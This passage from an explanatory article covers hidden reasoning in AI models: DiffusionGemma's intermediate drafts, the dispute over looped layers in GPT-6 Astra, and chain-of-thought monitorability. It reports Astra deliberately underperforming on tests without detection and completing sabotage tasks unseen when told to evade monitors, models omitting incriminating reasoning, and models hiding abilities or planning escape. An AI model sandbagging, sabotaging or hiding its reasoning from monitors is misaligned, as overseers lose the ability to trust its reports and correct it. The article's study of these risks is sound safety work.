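To find out which row is more accurate, Engels and colleagues first removed information from the vectors. At each position, they kept the probabilities of only the eight most likely words in one test, and of only the words with a probability above 3% in another. They spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. Scores on mathematics, science and programming tests stayed the same both times, so the model evidently doesn't need a rich hidden code in these vectors for such tasks.

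Engels and colleagues then used 800 prompts from real users to check what the remaining words were. With the 3% cutoff, more than 85% of the words, even in the first steps, matched or resembled a word within ten positions of the same place in the final text. When they kept the top eight words instead, many had no such match, mainly in the late steps, when one word has most of the probability and the other seven are close to noise. The criterion is generous, because a comma or a "the" will match something nearby in almost any text, and they don't report how often words from an unrelated text would match. Still, the two tests together are good evidence that most of what passes between steps is a draft of the answer.

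A draft can contain reasoning that is missing from the final text. Engels and colleagues asked the model to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" instead of any final digit 3. It often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the next numbers, then replaced it. The finished text therefore did not show the digit that the calculation depended on. In another example, the model had to say how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 before explaining why. It first wrote 9, filled in its reasoning after it, then went back and changed the answer to 8.

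Engels and colleagues also used a public set of tests to measure monitorability, which is how well an overseer can detect a model's behaviour or intentions from its reasoning. Some tests add a hint to the question, and a monitor has to tell from the output whether the hint influenced the model. Others use problems that can be solved only with certain theorems, and the monitor has to find one of those theorems in the reasoning. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 did about equally well. But the responses ran over many canvases, and DiffusionGemma reasons in ordinary text from one canvas to the next, so the tests may not detect a problem within a single canvas.

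The researchers warn that these DiffusionGemma results may not hold for later models. DiffusionGemma's vectors stay close to words because the design builds them from word embeddings. Other designs, larger canvases or a lot of reinforcement learning on final answers could make the states between steps much harder to read.

Sheffield and colleagues still count DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model despite this evidence, because its vectors fail their rule. They expect interpretability methods to work less well as models grow. Both positions are reasonable, since Engels and colleagues describe one trained model and the Redwood rule classifies designs before training. But a regulator or customer can't interpret a depth figure without knowing which states were counted as readable, a choice that changes the figure by a factor of 26 in this case.

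### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, or looped layers, in GPT-6 Astra. According to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), the source was an unnamed person "with knowledge of Astra's development". "Neuralese" is a popular name for reasoning in vectors that people can't read. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the Redwood measure, responded that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote that the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines.

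OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He neither confirmed nor denied the looping. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki also expected chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture and promised more details about Astra's design.

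His figure rules out extreme fears such as a model reasoning in vectors for hundreds of steps, which would make it hundreds of times as deep as a single pass. But the figure compares Astra with GPT-4, a 2023 model whose depth OpenAI hasn't published, and Astra's immediate predecessors may have been shallower than GPT-4. For example, if GPT-4 had 100 layers and the model before Astra had 70, Astra could have up to 200, almost three times as many. Sheffield and colleagues consider a two- or threefold increase possible. At the usual rate of growth, even a doubling would take more than three years.

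OpenAI released Astra on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra is less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected.

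The overview doesn't say how much monitorability decreased. Forkast reports from the longer system card that Astra's control over its chain of thought is 60.9%, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This measures how well a model can shape its written reasoning, so the rise is a reason to expect lower monitorability, but it doesn't measure the decrease.

OpenAI stresses that most of these findings come from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitors, and that the model is better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. That is encouraging, but if the flags came from a monitor that reads the chain of thought, the count could also have fallen because Astra's written reasoning was less incriminating.

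It is unclear whether looping caused the decrease. Raschka argues that it didn't, according to a Chinese translation of his article published by 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) as *万字详解GPT-6 Astra* (2026). In his view, better models write shorter chains because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. He points out that GPT-5.6 Luna needs 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, and nobody calls Sol less interpretable for that reason.

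But shorter chains can't fully explain Astra's lower monitorability. The Stack quotes the system card as finding lower monitorability "across most output token lengths", so Astra also did worse when its outputs were as long as its predecessor's. Astra's greater control over what it writes could explain this without any change in architecture. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth contributing significantly.

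Many of the objections concern what comes after Astra. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı* (2026), a Turkish report based on TechCrunch's coverage, gives two. Greenblatt mainly worries that OpenAI will scale up the technique until almost all of a model's reasoning is invisible to people. Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, warns that OpenAI could greatly increase looping and eliminate monitorability altogether. Several experts told Kahn they feared the precedent more than Astra itself, because other companies might copy the method and take it further.

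Press reports differ on how certain the looping is. Kahn and Forkast state it as fact, while Sheffield and colleagues attribute it to "some reporting" and rely on Pachocki's statement for the depth.

### Should developers keep reasoning in text?

In 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere called chain-of-thought monitoring a "fragile" opportunity and asked developers to study how to preserve it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* (2026) notes that Pachocki was one of them. Their argument rests partly on model depth, because a shallow model must write out some of its reasoning, even when this lets an overseer see it.

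Sheffield and colleagues apply this to serious misbehaviour, such as planning to escape a company's control. They argue that such planning requires developing a strategy and revising it repeatedly, which is serial work that a shallow model can't do silently. The Astra results are consistent with this. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Greater depth would extend the risk to tasks that need more. But some harmful behaviour, such as deliberately failing a test, needs little reasoning.

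*Astra is hard to monitor*, however, predicts that within a year written reasoning very probably won't be able to serve its present function. Astra's new ability to control its chain of thought supports this prediction, as does Pachocki's expectation that monitoring will get harder whatever the architecture. Written reasoning can also be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

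However, this is a poor argument for adding depth. If models are learning to leave incriminating thoughts out of their text, the remaining protection is that they can't do much reasoning without text, and extra depth weakens it. The stronger argument for looping is commercial. According to Hashim, looping gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model, which is also why a single company would find it hard to avoid using it.

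Latent models may turn out to be easier to interpret than ordinary ones. An observer can see alternatives in DiffusionGemma's drafts that a normal model never writes down, and Engels and colleagues suggest that a monitor with access to these drafts might do better than one that reads ordinary text. The small looped models of Sesodia and colleagues also offer some support, because their steps were easier to separate than those of an ordinary model of the same depth.

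Sheffield and colleagues expect the opposite at scale, where they think models with a lot of hidden depth will learn to follow several lines of thought at once and use concepts that people don't have. So far, interpretability methods have succeeded on small models solving problems with known steps and on a larger model whose vectors stay close to words. These results don't justify giving up readable text in a frontier model, especially since developers can apply the same methods to models that also write their reasoning.

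### What a depth figure leaves out

Depth measures how long a hidden chain of reasoning could be, but a model may use very little of that capacity. Coconut barely needs its extra depth on ProsQA, and Ouro-2.6B gets worse at olympiad problems when it runs more than four loops.

The figure doesn't show what the computation is for either. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is unusually deep for an open model because each of its 61 layers twice runs a long series of normalisation steps. By the Redwood count, these add

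$$61 \times 2 \times 100 = 12{,}200$$

to one path through the network. Each series works on just 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it couldn't hold a plan of any kind. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. Even without these steps, the longest remaining path is only 25% shorter.

Depth also doesn't measure parallel computation. A thousand agents that send each other vectors could do far more hidden work than one agent, even if the longest chain hardly grew. For such groups, Sheffield and colleagues propose also tracking the total computation between readable messages.

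Researchers can test what a model can do with its hidden capacity by giving it hard problems and forbidding it to write anything before the answer. Sheffield and colleagues favour using such tests alongside measures of depth, but they point out that the results depend on how hard researchers try to draw out the model's abilities. A model may underperform when it has to answer immediately, or may hide what it can do. Fine-tuning it on similar problems would help, but could also teach it an ability it didn't have before.
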